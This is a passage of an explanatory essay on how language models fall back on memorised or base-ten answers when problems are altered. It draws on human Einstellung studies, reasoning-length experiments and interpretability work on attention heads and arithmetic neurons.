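They also placed the original problem and its solution in the prompt, just before the edited problem. This should help a model that can adapt the solution and mislead one that copies it. On hard edits, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 57 problems right that it had previously got wrong, and 27 wrong that it had got right. o1-mini gained 24 and lost 24, so its score did not change. The researchers interpreted the losses as a misleading effect, but some must be due to chance, because these models don't always give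 the same answer twice and the study did not measure how many answers would have changed without the example. Overall, the original solution helped more than it harmed, and it helped more than an unrelated problem from the same branch of mathematics. Claude scored 49.5% with the original and 40.9% with the unrelated problem.

Newer models still lose accuracy on rewritten problems. *RIDE* (2025) reports drops for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on mathematics problems rewritten to be harder. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026), the accuracy of twelve models fell from 86.0% to 56.4% on computing problems for which fast methods exist, after repeated rewriting removed the textbook phrasing. Both results suggest that recognizing a problem helps a model solve it, but they are differences in accuracy and don't show how often a model applied the old method.

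### Habits and slips in people

Psychologists have studied the same kind of error in people since the 1940s. Abraham Luchins asked children and adults to measure out an amount of water using three unmarked jars, A, B and C. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, the solution is to fill B, pour off enough to fill A once and then fill C twice:

B − A − 2C = 127 − 21 − 6 = 100

After solving several problems this way, people kept using the same method where a shorter one would work, and often even where it failed. For example, if jars A, B and C hold 28, 76 and 3 units and the target is 25, the practised formula gives 42, but A − C gives 25. Luchins called this persistence *Einstellung*, and psychologists also call it a mental set.

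Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, measured how the habit of using a familiar method grows with practice. They gave 81 students between 0 and 40 practice problems that only a long formula solves. The students then tried problems that either the formula or a shorter method solves, and one that only the shorter method solves.

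| Practice problems | Used the short method on the first two problems that allowed it | Solved the problem that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

The groups were small, and the 43% is probably 6 students out of 14. But the first row gives a baseline that most tests of models lack, showing that nearly all students from the same population solve the problem when they have not practised another method. The students who failed after 40 practice problems could certainly still subtract 3 from 28, but practice had changed which method they tried.

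Small changes in the situation also affect whether people use the short method. When Luchins gave schoolchildren the problems as a stressful speed test, 95 out of 98 (97%) failed the problem that needs the short method, compared with 58% of children without the stress. A written warning, "Don't be blind", led more than half of his participants to use the simplest solution on the problems that followed. In Crooks and McNeil's experiment, the number of students who used the short method on both problems rose from 24 to 44 after they had tried the one problem where the long method fails.

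Everyday slips follow a similar pattern. *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour* describes "capture errors", in which a more practised action replaces the intended one, as when someone opens a browser to pay a bill and starts answering email. *Conflicted between Goal-Directed and Habitual Control, an fMRI Investigation* gives the example of a distracted driver who ends up at the old office instead of the new one. The driver knows where the new office is, but the destination alone wouldn't distinguish this driver from one who had never learned about the move.

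*Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition* distinguishes short-term sets, which come from recent practice, as with the water jars, from long-term sets, which come from expertise. A model's preference for base ten resembles expertise because it comes from training. The closest equivalent to recent practice is a worked example in the prompt, such as the original solutions that Huang and colleagues provided.

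*Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) compares models with physicians, who also have long-term habits. It uses 100 questions that each suggest a routine response but contain a detail that rules it out. In one, a drowsy patient takes blood thinners, which normally calls for a head scan to look for bleeding in the brain. But the patient was born without a brain (anencephaly), so the right choice is to gather more information. Five physicians averaged 66%, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 75%.

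On the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, Claude was reliably right on 11 and reliably wrong on 5. This comparison favours Claude, because the researchers chose these questions because the physicians had failed them. There were only five physicians, and some of those failures would not recur with a different five. The results still show that trained doctors make these mistakes too, and few people would conclude from such a mistake that a doctor thinks a patient without a brain can have a brain bleed. *MedEinst* (2026) is less favourable to models, reporting that reasoning models still tend to give habitual diagnoses when someone changes the key evidence in a case.

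So a person who makes an intrusion error may still have the general procedure, and the error alone does not show that a model lacks it. The comparison with people does not show that the model *has* the procedure, either. We conclude that the students can subtract because we have separate evidence that they can. We need separate evidence for a model too, such as success on the same task under a different prompt.

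### Can a memorized answer override a general ability?

One hypothesis is that a model that gives the familiar answer to a changed question also has a more general ability that could have found the right answer, but the memorized answer overrides it. Training could produce this because it strengthens whatever helps a model predict the next word. Recalling the solution to a famous riddle predicts the text very well, and working it out helps too, so training can strengthen both. Altered versions are rare in the training text, so the model gets little practice in suppressing the memorized answer when a word changes. Later training may improve the model's reasoning without removing the memorized answer.

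The altered riddles fit this hypothesis well because models almost certainly have the ability they require. A model that can solve competition mathematics can work out that one night after Sunday is Monday. If it gives a trick answer, something probably displaced the simple calculation, and the memory test suggests what that was. Repeated attempts at the same mathematics problem also support the hypothesis. Huang and colleagues ran the edited round-table problem 20 times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved it in ten runs. In three of the ten failures, it treated the new condition as the old one. Claude could therefore solve the edited problem but sometimes solved the familiar one instead. Similarly, o1-mini correctly gave only the smallest integer in 15 of 20 runs and listed all the solutions in the other five.

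But the hypothesis explains less than it first seems to. Models with little memory of the riddles also failed on the altered versions, and an answer that a model hasn't memorized can't override anything. Widening the hypothesis to include a learned habit of looking for tricks seems necessary, but it makes the predictions less specific. To explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's results, the hypothesis must also include some ability to suppress the memorized answer. In the mathematics test, most errors did not match the original answer, and many were ordinary failures at harder mathematics, where the models may not have had an adequate general ability for memory to override.

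Another explanation of the riddle errors is that the model misjudges what the questioner wants. People who ask "How is that possible?" usually think that something needs explaining, so a model may reasonably take the question as a request for a trick. Fascendini and colleagues consider a version of this explanation, in which the model makes a sensible statistical guess from the form of the question. They reply that it makes no difference, because the model still fails to check whether the content calls for a trick. That is a fair criticism of the model's behaviour, but the difference matters for explaining the errors, because a model whose memory overrides its calculation may have read the question correctly.

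A plain control question would help decide between these explanations. For example, if a cowboy arrives on Sunday and stays one night, on which day does he leave? A model that answers Monday here but gives an answer about a horse in the riddle has the ability and fails to use it. If it still gives an answer about a horse when the riddle comes with a note that there is no trick, override explains the error better than misreading does. Fascendini and colleagues did not include such controls, and they say they have not established which features of a riddle trigger the search for a trick.

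Under the override hypothesis, a model could have both a stored base-ten routine and a general procedure for addition, and answer 89 in the base-nine task because the base-ten routine overrides the general one. The riddles make this plausible, but they can't establish it for arithmetic. Working out the day after Sunday is so easy that we can assume a model can do it, but whether it can add in base nine is still in question.

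## What written-out reasoning changes

When a model writes out its steps, we can see its stated method for a sum in an unusual base, and sometimes where that method goes wrong. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* prints two attempts at 66+50 in base seven by an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama that DeepSeek trained to reason at length. The right answer is 146, and the base-ten answer is 116. In the successful attempt, the researchers made the model's reasoning begin with "Okay", and it solved the sum twice, using two different methods.

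### Two routes to 146

The model first converted both numbers to decimal, added 48 and 35, and converted the total, 83, back to base seven. Since 83 = 1×49 + 4×7 + 6×1, the result was 146. It then checked the result by adding in columns. For 6 + 5, it divided 11 by 7, wrote down the remainder, 4, and carried 1.

Conversion and the column method differ less than they seem to, because both rely on base-ten addition. Conversion does all its adding in base ten, so it looks like a way around a stored base-ten routine, while the column method looks more like a general procedure. But the column method also adds 6 and 5 in base ten to get eleven. It then divides by seven, writes the remainder as the digit and carries the quotient. The model never uses a base-seven table in which 6+5 is 14. The method is general because the divisor is the base, so the same steps solve 27+62 in base nine when 9 replaces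 7.

A model that carries out either route correctly can follow a procedure that takes the base as an input, at least when it writes out the steps. We would say that a person who worked this way could add in any base. But writing out the steps makes the task much easier. No column total in base seven exceeds 13, so each step needs only an easy base-ten sum and a small division, and the text stores the result until the model needs it. Success is therefore little evidence that the model could find 146 without writing out steps, as the direct-answer tests by Wu and colleagues required. In their experiments, written reasoning raised GPT-4's score in base nine and lowered it in base eight.

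Without the "Okay", the same model wrote much less and answered 116. Its steps were nearly right. It found that 6+0 is 6 and 6+5 is eleven, divided eleven by seven, and decided to write 4 and carry 1, which gives 146, but then stated the sum as 116. In the tidier solution that followed, it repeated these steps, added the carry to itself to get 2, didn't use the 2, and gave 116 again.

By definition, 116 is an intrusion error, but the model may never have added 66 and 50 in base ten. It had just written "11", and putting 11 in front of a 6 also makes 116. We can't tell from one transcript which happened. Either way, the model used the base correctly in one line but not in the next.

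### Base seven and base ten over 32 attempts

In October 2026, *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* compared the two bases on a much larger scale, using eight reasoning models that anyone can download: four that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The researchers tested addition and multiplication in each base with numbers of one to ten digits. This made 320 conditions across the eight models, each with 50 problems that the model attempted 32 times. The base-seven addition prompt stated the rule for carrying at seven, so that test mainly measures whether a model can apply the rule reliably, not whether it remembers it.

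In base-ten addition, every model solved every problem at least once, whatever the length of the numbers. In base-seven multiplication, an average of 40% of the problems were still unsolved after 32 attempts, and more than half were unsolved in 33 of the 80 conditions. The reasoning was also longer, averaging 7,391 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt, compared with 2,702 for base-ten addition. The two tasks differ in operation as well as base, so we can't tell how much of the extra length comes from the base.

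The benefit of more attempts varied enormously. These are some of the results for the DeepSeek models in base seven:

| Model size | Task | Right on the first attempt | Right at least once in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Addition, 3 digits | 8% | 98% |
| 14B | Multiplication, 6 digits | 14% | 84% |
| 7B | Multiplication, 4 digits | 0% | 26% |
| 1.5B | Multiplication, 7 or more digits | 0% | 0% |

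The first row is strong evidence against a base-ten routine working alone. If the researchers drew the numbers evenly from all three-digit base-seven numerals, about 14% of the sums have no carry and therefore the same answer in both bases. A model that always added in base ten would score about 14% on the first attempt and still 14% after 32. The 1.5B model started lower, at 8%, and reached 98%. A model with an 11.5% chance of success on every attempt at every problem would do almost exactly that:

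1 − (1 − 0.115)^32 ≈ 0.98

Random guessing could not produce this result, because the sums have nearly 600 possible values. So this small model had a method that works in base seven but carried it out correctly only about one time in nine. Its wrong answers may well include many base-ten answers, but the study doesn't sort errors by type.

The failures in multiplication look less like intrusion. The 7B model left 6% of three-digit problems unsolved and 74% of four-digit ones. If it had been multiplying in base ten, it should have failed on the three-digit problems too, since nearly all of them have different answers in the two bases. A better explanation is that longer calculations gave it more chances to slip. Some attempts may also have hit the researchers' limit of 10,240 tokens. GPT-OSS 120B's results in base-seven multiplication are harder to explain, since they did not simply get worse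 as the numbers grew from their shortest lengths. Repeating the same mistake on every attempt, such as answering in base ten, could leave even a short problem unsolved, but only a tally of the model's wrong answers could show whether this happened.

### Stronger models, and gains in base ten

The eight models date from 2025 and were not the strongest available that year. Most results for stronger models are for ordinary arithmetic, where progress has been fast. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), GPT-5.5 correctly answered 99.8% of a set of arithmetic problems and 98.5% of four-digit multiplications without writing any steps. GPT-5.2 scored 23.2% and 33.2%. A model that can multiply four-digit numbers without written steps can probably add two-digit numbers in base nine when it writes out its working, but this is an inference from base-ten results.

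A model can also use a program to do the calculation. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on long additions when it could run code, which it usually did by writing a short Python script. Python has a function that reads a numeral in a specified base, so `int("27", 9)` gives 25. When a model uses this function to get a base-nine sum right, we learn that it gave the function the right base, but we don't learn how the model itself adds.

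Written reasoning helps with the familiar task too, which makes gains in unusual bases harder to interpret. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested GPT-5 on ordinary arithmetic at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. Accuracy rose from 76.6% to 98.4% in addition and from 14.2% to 97.8% in multiplication. If reasoning raises a model's score in base nine by 20 points, some of that gain may be unrelated to the base.

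Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, compared how much written-out reasoning helped on familiar and changed calculations. They tested OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on formulas from school mathematics problems. The changed versions used larger numbers, decimals or base two.

| Formulas | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
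|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 33.3% | 89.8% |
| Changed | 11.3% | 39.3% |

The gap between the rows grows from 22 percentage points to about 50, and Li and colleagues conclude that written reasoning makes dependence on memorized patterns worse. That conclusion depends on measuring the gains in points, because accuracy rose by a factor of 3.5 on the changed formulas and only 2.7 on the familiar ones. The table also pools base two with the other changes, and a formula with larger numbers would be harder even for a model with no default.

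### When reasoning leads back to the familiar problem

Longer reasoning has mostly helped so far, but Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found the opposite with changed puzzles and competition problems. One puzzle is based on Fibonacci's rabbits. In the original, each mature pair produces a new pair every month, and the task is to work out how many pairs there will be. In the changed version, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number stays the same. A reasoning model interpreted this condition as *temporarily* infertile and calculated the usual growing sequence.

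The test has 164 items. Eighty are puzzles based on ten well-known originals, with changes that make the solution trivial. The other 84 are mathematics problems, 34 from the AIME competition and 50 from the hardest level of MATH. A language model proposed five changes to each mathematics problem, a second model removed invalid ones, and a person checked the rest.

The researchers compared models that reason at length with related models that don't, and sampled 16 answers to each question. They told both kinds to reason step by step, so the comparison is between long and short reasoning, and neither side answers directly. A separate language model read the beginning of each response and judged whether it took account of the changed condition. These are results on the puzzles:

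| Models | Right, short reasoning | Right, long reasoning | Condition noted, short | Condition noted, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 84.2% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 86.2% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54.0% | 50.6% | 80.0% | 97.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 89.3% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B and QwQ 32B | 30.2% | 38.4% | 73.0% | 97.7% |

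Qwen3 32B shows the effect most clearly. With long reasoning, it noted the condition more often but solved far fewer puzzles. Of the responses that noted the condition, 38.3% were right with long reasoning, compared with 74.3% with short reasoning. About 59% of all its long-reasoning responses noted the condition and were still wrong, compared with 22% of its short-reasoning ones. But Gemini hardly changed, and QwQ did better than the model it came from. On the mathematics problems, the long-reasoning version scored lower in all six of these pairs, although several of the differences are small compared with the error margins.

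Jang and colleagues sort the failures into three kinds. In "interpretation overload", a model keeps reinterpreting a condition that has a plain meaning, as with the rabbits. In "input distrust", it treats part of the prompt as the user's mistake. For example, when a prompt stated that its puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi (a puzzle about moving discs between pegs), a model treated the statement as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi. In "partial instruction attention", the model follows only some of the conditions, usually the later or more noticeable ones.

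Distrusting the input is sometimes reasonable, since people make typing errors and a puzzle about rabbits that never breed is an odd thing to ask. To test whether distrust was causing the failures, the researchers tried three notes telling Qwen3 32B that the problem contained no errors and that it should follow the text as given. Accuracy on the changed AIME problems rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%. Doubt about what the user meant can therefore explain some of the failures, but many remained even when the notes left little reason for doubt.

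Cutting the reasoning short helped more. The researchers stopped Qwen3 32B after a set number of tokens and made it answer:

| Limit on reasoning | Changed AIME problems | Original AIME problems |
|---|---|---|
| Usual setting | 29.6% | 72.8% |
| 10,000 tokens | 36.0% | 57.4% |
| 6,000 tokens | 39.7% | 50.0% |
| 2,000 tokens | 51.5% | 28.7% |

Longer reasoning helps with sums in base seven but hurts on the changed puzzles, possibly because it favours whichever answer takes more work to reach. In base seven, the right answer takes more steps than the familiar one, while in the changed puzzles the right answer is obvious and the familiar solution is long. The original AIME problems also fit this explanation, since they need long solutions and models do worse on them when forced to stop early. So does a test of capital cities in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, where longer reasoning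 lowered accuracy. A small DeepSeek model correctly named Athens as the capital of Greece when its reasoning began with "The", but when its reasoning began with "Okay", it wrote several paragraphs of doubt and settled on Thessaloniki.

The kind of condition probably matters too. In a written base-seven sum, the model has to use the number seven in every column or conversion, and it can check one method against the other. The phrase "permanently infertile" appears only once, and the usual calculation doesn't depend on it. A puzzle with a trivial answer also looks like a mistake, while a base-seven sum doesn't. These explanations are guesses, because nobody varied the differences separately.

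The study's nearest equivalent to an intrusion share is the share of reasoning paragraphs that resemble the solution to the original problem more than the solution to the changed one. It doesn't count how many wrong answers matched the original ones. Accuracy hardly fell until the paragraph share passed about 40%, presumably because some of the original solution is harmless or even useful. In responses that ended in a wrong answer, the share grew as the reasoning went on, which suggests that models tended to shift gradually towards the familiar problem.

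### Where the default enters

A model could lose track of the changed condition when it reads the question, during a single step, or when it states the answer. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, tested such stages separately on eleven sets of tasks, including the sums from Wu and colleagues. Models had to name the parts of a problem and how they depend on one another, then say which condition had changed, and finally give the new intermediate steps and answer. At each stage the researchers supplied the correct results of the earlier stages, so that an earlier mistake could not cause a later one.

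The seven models were generally good at saying which condition had changed, across most of the tasks. They had more trouble with the later stages of sums such as 14+57, which is 73 in base eight and 71 in base ten. The researchers took the intermediate steps to be conversion to base ten and back. All seven models scored about five to seven points lower for the answer than for the steps. GPT-5 scored 87.8 out of 100 for the steps and 82.7 for the answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.1 and 65.4, and Llama 4 Scout, the weakest, scored 59.1 and 52.4.

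This suggests that reading the condition is rarely the main problem, which is consistent with GPT-4 passing comprehension checks in 2023. The evidence about the steps is weaker. A model can name "convert to base eight" as a step without being able to do it, and one that correctly added in columns might lose marks because the key expected conversion. GPT-5's scores also seem low for two-digit sums, so some of its replies may have lost marks for being worded differently from the key. Without a count of 71s, we don't know whether the wrong answers were intrusions.

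Li and colleagues looked for errors in single tokens. OLMo 2's training text is public, so they could count how often one token follows another. For each wrong token, they took the model's 20 most probable tokens at that point and checked whether their probabilities tracked three kinds of frequency: how often each candidate comes after the few words just before it, how often it appears with important words from the question, and how often it appears with words from earlier in the reasoning. The first kind was the best match for 44% to 67% of the wrong tokens, depending on the task. For the formulas, it was the best match for 52% in the familiar versions and 44% in the changed ones. With three candidate sources, chance alone would give about a third, so 44% is not very impressive. A match between probabilities and frequencies is also only a correlation.

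Still, the result suggests a likely way for base ten to affect a single column. In almost all written text, "7+2 =" is followed by 9, but a model working in base nine has to write 10. In the successful transcript for 66+50, the model avoids this conflict by first writing the common continuation, "6 + 5 is 11", and then using division to convert the sum to base nine. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4 also made most of its base-sixteen mistakes in the single-digit sums, though they did not count how many of those wrong sums were the decimal answers.

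Some errors in unusual bases are miscalculations rather than intrusions from base ten. In a base-two example from Li and colleagues, OLMo 2 correctly halved 100101100 to get 10010110, then gave its decimal value as 180 instead of 150. Reading the numeral as base ten would not give 180, so the model attempted the right conversion but made a mistake in it.

A model can also fall back on the default after getting every step right, as the Llama model did when it worked out "write 4, carry 1" and then answered 116. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) also describes correct reasoning followed by wrong results, in logic problems where the prompt defines the operators in tables and gives some of them invented names. Such cases limit what we can learn from written reasoning. The steps in the Llama transcript lead to 146, so something else must have produced the 116, and the transcript does not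 show what.

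## Interventions inside models doing addition

If a model reaches its base-eight answers by correcting base-ten ones, disabling the correction should make it give the base-ten answers instead. Ye and colleagues tested this on a model whose internal activity they could read and change.

### Swapping and disabling parts of a model

A language model splits text into tokens and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. The lists pass through a stack of layers, where attention heads and neurons add to them. An attention head brings in information from earlier tokens. At the last "=" of a prompt, for example, it might bring in information from the answers to earlier sums. Neurons work only on the list at their own position, and they do much of the calculating. After the final layer, the model uses the list at the last position to score every possible next token. Gemma-2 9B, the Google model that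 Ye and colleagues studied most closely, has 42 layers with 16 heads each, or 672 heads in all.

To find out which components matter, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and save the activity from both runs. They then repeat one run, but replace a chosen component's output with its output from the other run. If the model now gives the other prompt's answer, that component carried the difference between the prompts. Researchers can also disable a component by setting its output to zero or to an average value, which is called ablation. Both methods show how a component affects the answer, not just that its activity correlates with it. However, a model with disabled components may do things that the intact model never does.

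### Off-by-one addition

Most of the study concerns a simpler task than base-eight addition. The prompt contains solved sums whose answers are all one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and then asks for 3+3. A model that picks up the pattern answers 7 instead of the usual 6. All six models that Ye and colleagues tested could do the task to some extent, and all improved with more examples. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect after eight examples. The numbers in these tests ran up to 999, and the correct answer never appeared among the example answers, so the models could not have copied it.

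To find the heads responsible in Gemma-2, the researchers used sums of single digits. They ran the model on a prompt with off-by-one answers and on the same prompt with ordinary answers. Then they replaced the output of one head at a time and measured how far the model's preference moved from 7 back towards 6. They found 18 heads that mattered, and they propose that these work in three steps:

- When the model reads "1+1=", it has already drafted the answer 2, but the next token is 3. At that token, eight heads look back at the "=" and record the mismatch.
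- At the last "=" in the prompt, six heads look back at the answers in the examples, pick up the recorded mismatch and push the draft answer up by one.
- In the last two layers, four heads seem to settle the choice between 6 and 7. Ye and colleagues admit that they don't understand these heads well.

The evidence is strongest for the six heads in the middle step. With 16 examples in the prompt, the intact model got 86% of the off-by-one sums right. When the researchers replaced the six heads' output with their output from the ordinary run, accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum 100% of the time. Replacing six randomly chosen heads made little difference. Setting the six heads' output to zero had the same effect as replacing it, which suggests that the model's return to ordinary addition did not depend on information in the replacement output.

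In another experiment, the researchers took the output of these six heads and three weaker ones and added it to the model's computation on a prompt like "2=2, 3=?", which involves no addition. This raised the score for 4. Each head contributed a different part of the effect. One raised the score of the next number, another raised the scores of all larger digits, and others lowered the score of the number itself or the one below it. So these heads carry a shift that the model can apply to any number, rather than a method of adding two numbers.

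The timing fits too. The researchers converted the activity after each layer into a provisional answer. The runs with ordinary and off-by-one examples looked much the same until about layer 25, and the sharpest shift towards the off-by-one answer came after layer 38.

The 18 heads do not explain everything. Let F be the model's score for the ordinary answer minus its score for the off-by-one answer, averaged over the test sums. With ordinary examples F was 7.17, and with off-by-one examples it was −1.26. When only the 18 heads could carry the change, F was 0.56, so they account for

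(7.17 − 0.56) / (7.17 + 1.26) ≈ 78%

of the shift. But 0.56 is still positive, which means that with these heads alone the model would, on average, have slightly preferred the ordinary answer. Adding six more heads raised the share to 89%, which is just enough to tip the preference. Ye and colleagues found similar groups of heads in Llama-3 8B, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, and disabling the middle group returned each of these models to ordinary addition.

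### Base eight without naming the base

Off-by-one addition is almost by definition an ordinary sum plus a correction, but a model could do base-eight addition without the ordinary sum, by carrying at eight. Ye and colleagues gave Gemma-2 a prompt with 32 solved sums in base eight, such as 25+16=43 and 60+16=76, followed by a new one, without naming the base.

They used only sums whose answers have two digits in both bases. With this restriction, the carry formula allows just two possibilities: the base-eight answer either equals the base-ten answer or is 2 higher. In the algorithm that the researchers proposed, the total of the two units digits decides the correction:

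| Units total | Example | Base-ten answer | Correction | Base-eight answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | 60+16 | 76 | None | 76 |
| 8 or 9 | 13+35 | 48 | Change both digits | 50 |
| 10 or more | 25+16 | 41 | Add 2 to the units digit | 43 |

In the middle row, the units add up to eight, which carries in base eight but not in base ten. The 8 has to become 0 and the 4 become 5. In the last row, the units add up to eleven, which carries in both bases, so the first digit is already right and only the 1 has to change.

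Ye and colleagues tested 100 sums of each kind and recorded which digits of the base-ten answer the model had changed. The correct behaviour is in bold:

| Change needed | Changed neither digit | Changed only the units | Changed only the first digit | Changed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | **93** | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Both digits | 68 | 0 | 16 | **16** |
| Units only | 83 | **14** | 0 | 0 |

Three answers in the last row fall outside these categories.

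The model gave the base-ten answer unchanged in 68% of the cases where both digits had to change, and in 83% of those where only the units digit did. These are intrusion errors, and here we can calculate the intrusion share, which Wu and colleagues left out of their study. The model got 170 of the 200 discriminating items wrong, and 151 of those wrong answers (89%) were the base-ten sum. Slips can't explain many of these, because they would have had to miss the right answer by exactly 2 over and over, and the model made no mistakes in the underlying base-ten sums.

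The 16 answers in which only the first digit changed are partial intrusions. For 13+35, such an answer would be 58. Gemma-2 writes numbers one digit at a time from the left, so it would have to raise the 4 to a 5 before writing the units digit, and then write 8 as if nothing had carried. The opposite mixture, in which only the units digit changes (40 in this example), never occurred.

When the researchers disabled the six heads they had found using off-by-one addition, the model gave the base-ten sum for all 300 problems. It now missed the 30 discriminating sums it had solved before, but correctly answered the seven easy sums it had previously got wrong.

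### The "add 22" shortcut

An earlier study with the same first author, *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* (Ye, Axmed and colleagues, 2023), had already raised the possibility of such shortcuts. In it, GPT-4 wrote and improved instructions for a weaker model. In one trial the task was base-eight addition, but GPT-4 saw only examples and was not told the base. It came up with its own rule: add the numbers normally, then add 2 if both are below 50, and 22 otherwise.

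The rule works for 5+6, where 11+2 gives 13, and for 75+7, where 82+22 gives 104, because one carry out of the units adds 2 and two carries add 22. The size of the numbers is a rough guide because numbers of 50 or more usually make the second column carry. But the rule doesn't check for carries, so for 60+16 it gives 98, which is not a valid number in base eight.

We can work out how well someone would do with this rule on two-digit numbers. If the units don't carry, the rule is always wrong, because it adds 2 or 22 where the right amount is 0 or, for a carry out of the second column alone, 20. The units carry for 28 of the 64 possible pairs of units digits. When they do, the rule is right for 44 of the 49 possible pairs of first digits (47+45 is one of the failures, since the answer is 114 and the rule gives 94). The share of right answers is therefore

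28/64 × 44/49 ≈ 39%

The base-ten answer is wrong for all of these sums. On a test that contains only such sums, like the one by Wu and colleagues, the rule would score about 52%. A model could therefore get about half of a base-eight test right without carrying at eight. GPT-4's 82.3% on directly answered sums is too high to come from this rule alone, but we could learn very little about how a model adds from a score of around 50%.

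The experiment on Gemma-2 tests only whether and when the model adds 2, not the full rule. All of the answers have two digits, so the second column never carries and 22 is never the right amount to add. Gemma-2 usually added nothing, so it added 2 less often than GPT-4's rule would.

### A correction, or a base setting?

Disabling the six heads made every answer a base-ten answer, as default plus correction predicts. But that result alone would also fit a rival explanation, in which the model has a general procedure for addition and the six heads supply it with the number eight. Without those heads, the procedure would fall back on ten and produce the base-ten sum every time.

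The six heads' other effects count against this alternative. They push 3 up to 4 when there is no sum to work out. They also help with tasks unrelated to bases, such as replacing each letter with the one two places later in the alphabet, or giving the option after the correct one in a multiple-choice test. Disabling the six heads cut accuracy on the letter task to 36%, and disabling the three weaker ones as well cut it to zero. Heads that shift an answer would be expected to move letters along the alphabet, but it would be odd for heads that deliver a base to an adding procedure to do so.

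The seven spoiled sums support the same conclusion. A procedure that carries at eight would not alter 60+16, because nothing in that sum carries, but a model that has learned "sometimes add 2" might well add 2 there by mistake. These errors can't have been slips in ordinary addition, because they disappeared when the heads were turned off.

Default plus correction explains Gemma-2's behaviour best. In this account, the model has a reliable base-ten routine and a correction that it triggers badly. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model could learn a simple shift from examples but not when to apply it. They did not track the provisional answers layer by layer in base eight, so the order of the steps there is inferred from the off-by-one task.

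It is much less certain how far this extends to the original question, 27+62 in base nine. Wu and colleagues told their models the base, whereas Gemma-2 had to work out a rule from examples. Many of those examples look like normal addition and the others are off by 2, so a shift is a natural guess. A model that reads the words "base eight" could instead use whatever it learned about that base from programmers' web pages. In the tests by O'Brien and colleagues, stating the rule also helped most models more than examples did. Some of the 151 base-ten answers may therefore reflect a failure to find the rule rather than an inability to follow it.

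Gemma-2 9B is a small model from 2024, and it had to answer without writing any steps. Even if it has no procedure that takes the base as an input, a larger model may have one. Ye and colleagues did not try the more direct test of stating the base and then swapping the activity that represents it.

### Six months after August

Adding months also requires an adjustment to ordinary addition. Six months after August is February, because August is the eighth month, 8+6 is 14, and 14−12 is 2. This resembles the units column of a sum in base twelve, where eight and six make one twelve with two left over, except that with months the carry is dropped.

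In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. Earlier researchers had found that language models arrange the months in a circle in their internal activity, with December next to January. This gave good reason to expect something other than ordinary addition, because a model could start at August and move six places round the circle to February without ever producing the number 14.

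Feucht and colleagues found that the model does produce 14. They first found that the model combines the month and the number of months in the neurons of layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. When they then took the relevant part of the activity from "6+8=" and put it into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. For months, this worked about as often as the model answered such questions correctly without intervention.

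In the reverse experiment, which is more telling, the researchers took the activity from "six months after August" and put it into an ordinary sum. The model answered 14, or sometimes 114. If it had gone round the circle, the activity should have contained February, or perhaps 2. Across all cases, the model gave the expected sum, with or without an extra hundred, more than 60% of the time, and the intervention never made it more likely to name a month. Activity from questions whose answer is March produced 3 if the count stayed within the year and 15 if it ran into the next.

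Feucht and colleagues found that the same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer, did the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Disabling them cut the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. Each of the 28 tracks the remainder when the sum is divided by a particular number: 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For example, a sum of 14 leaves remainders of 0, 4 and 4 when divided by 2, 5 and 10. These divisors suit base ten. A method built for months would need the remainder on division by 12, which these neurons don't track.

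The researchers also used these remainders to steer the model. In the question "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. When they changed the model's activity so that the remainders matched 6, its answers shifted towards June. They had to make the change ten times larger for this to work, so other activity in the model probably carries some of the same information.

The method also explains the model's errors. Llama answered every question about months correctly when the sum was 12 or less and needed no subtraction, but it got 55% right when the sum was larger. If the model moved around a circle instead, passing January should be no harder than passing June. In many of the failures, the model added correctly but did not convert the total into the right month. For example, "Twenty months after October" should give 10 + 20 = 30 and then June. When the model answered questions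 like this wrongly, moving its internal activity into an ordinary addition problem produced the correct total in 63% of cases.

These errors show that a model can calculate correctly and still give a wrong answer, which can't be learned from the answer alone. They are not quite intrusion errors, because the model doesn't answer "30".

Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and they did not work out how it converts 14 to February. The weekday results are also less clear-cut. The totals were consistently four too high, and they had to allow for this in the other experiments without being sure why it happened.

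### Whether a reused base-ten adder is general

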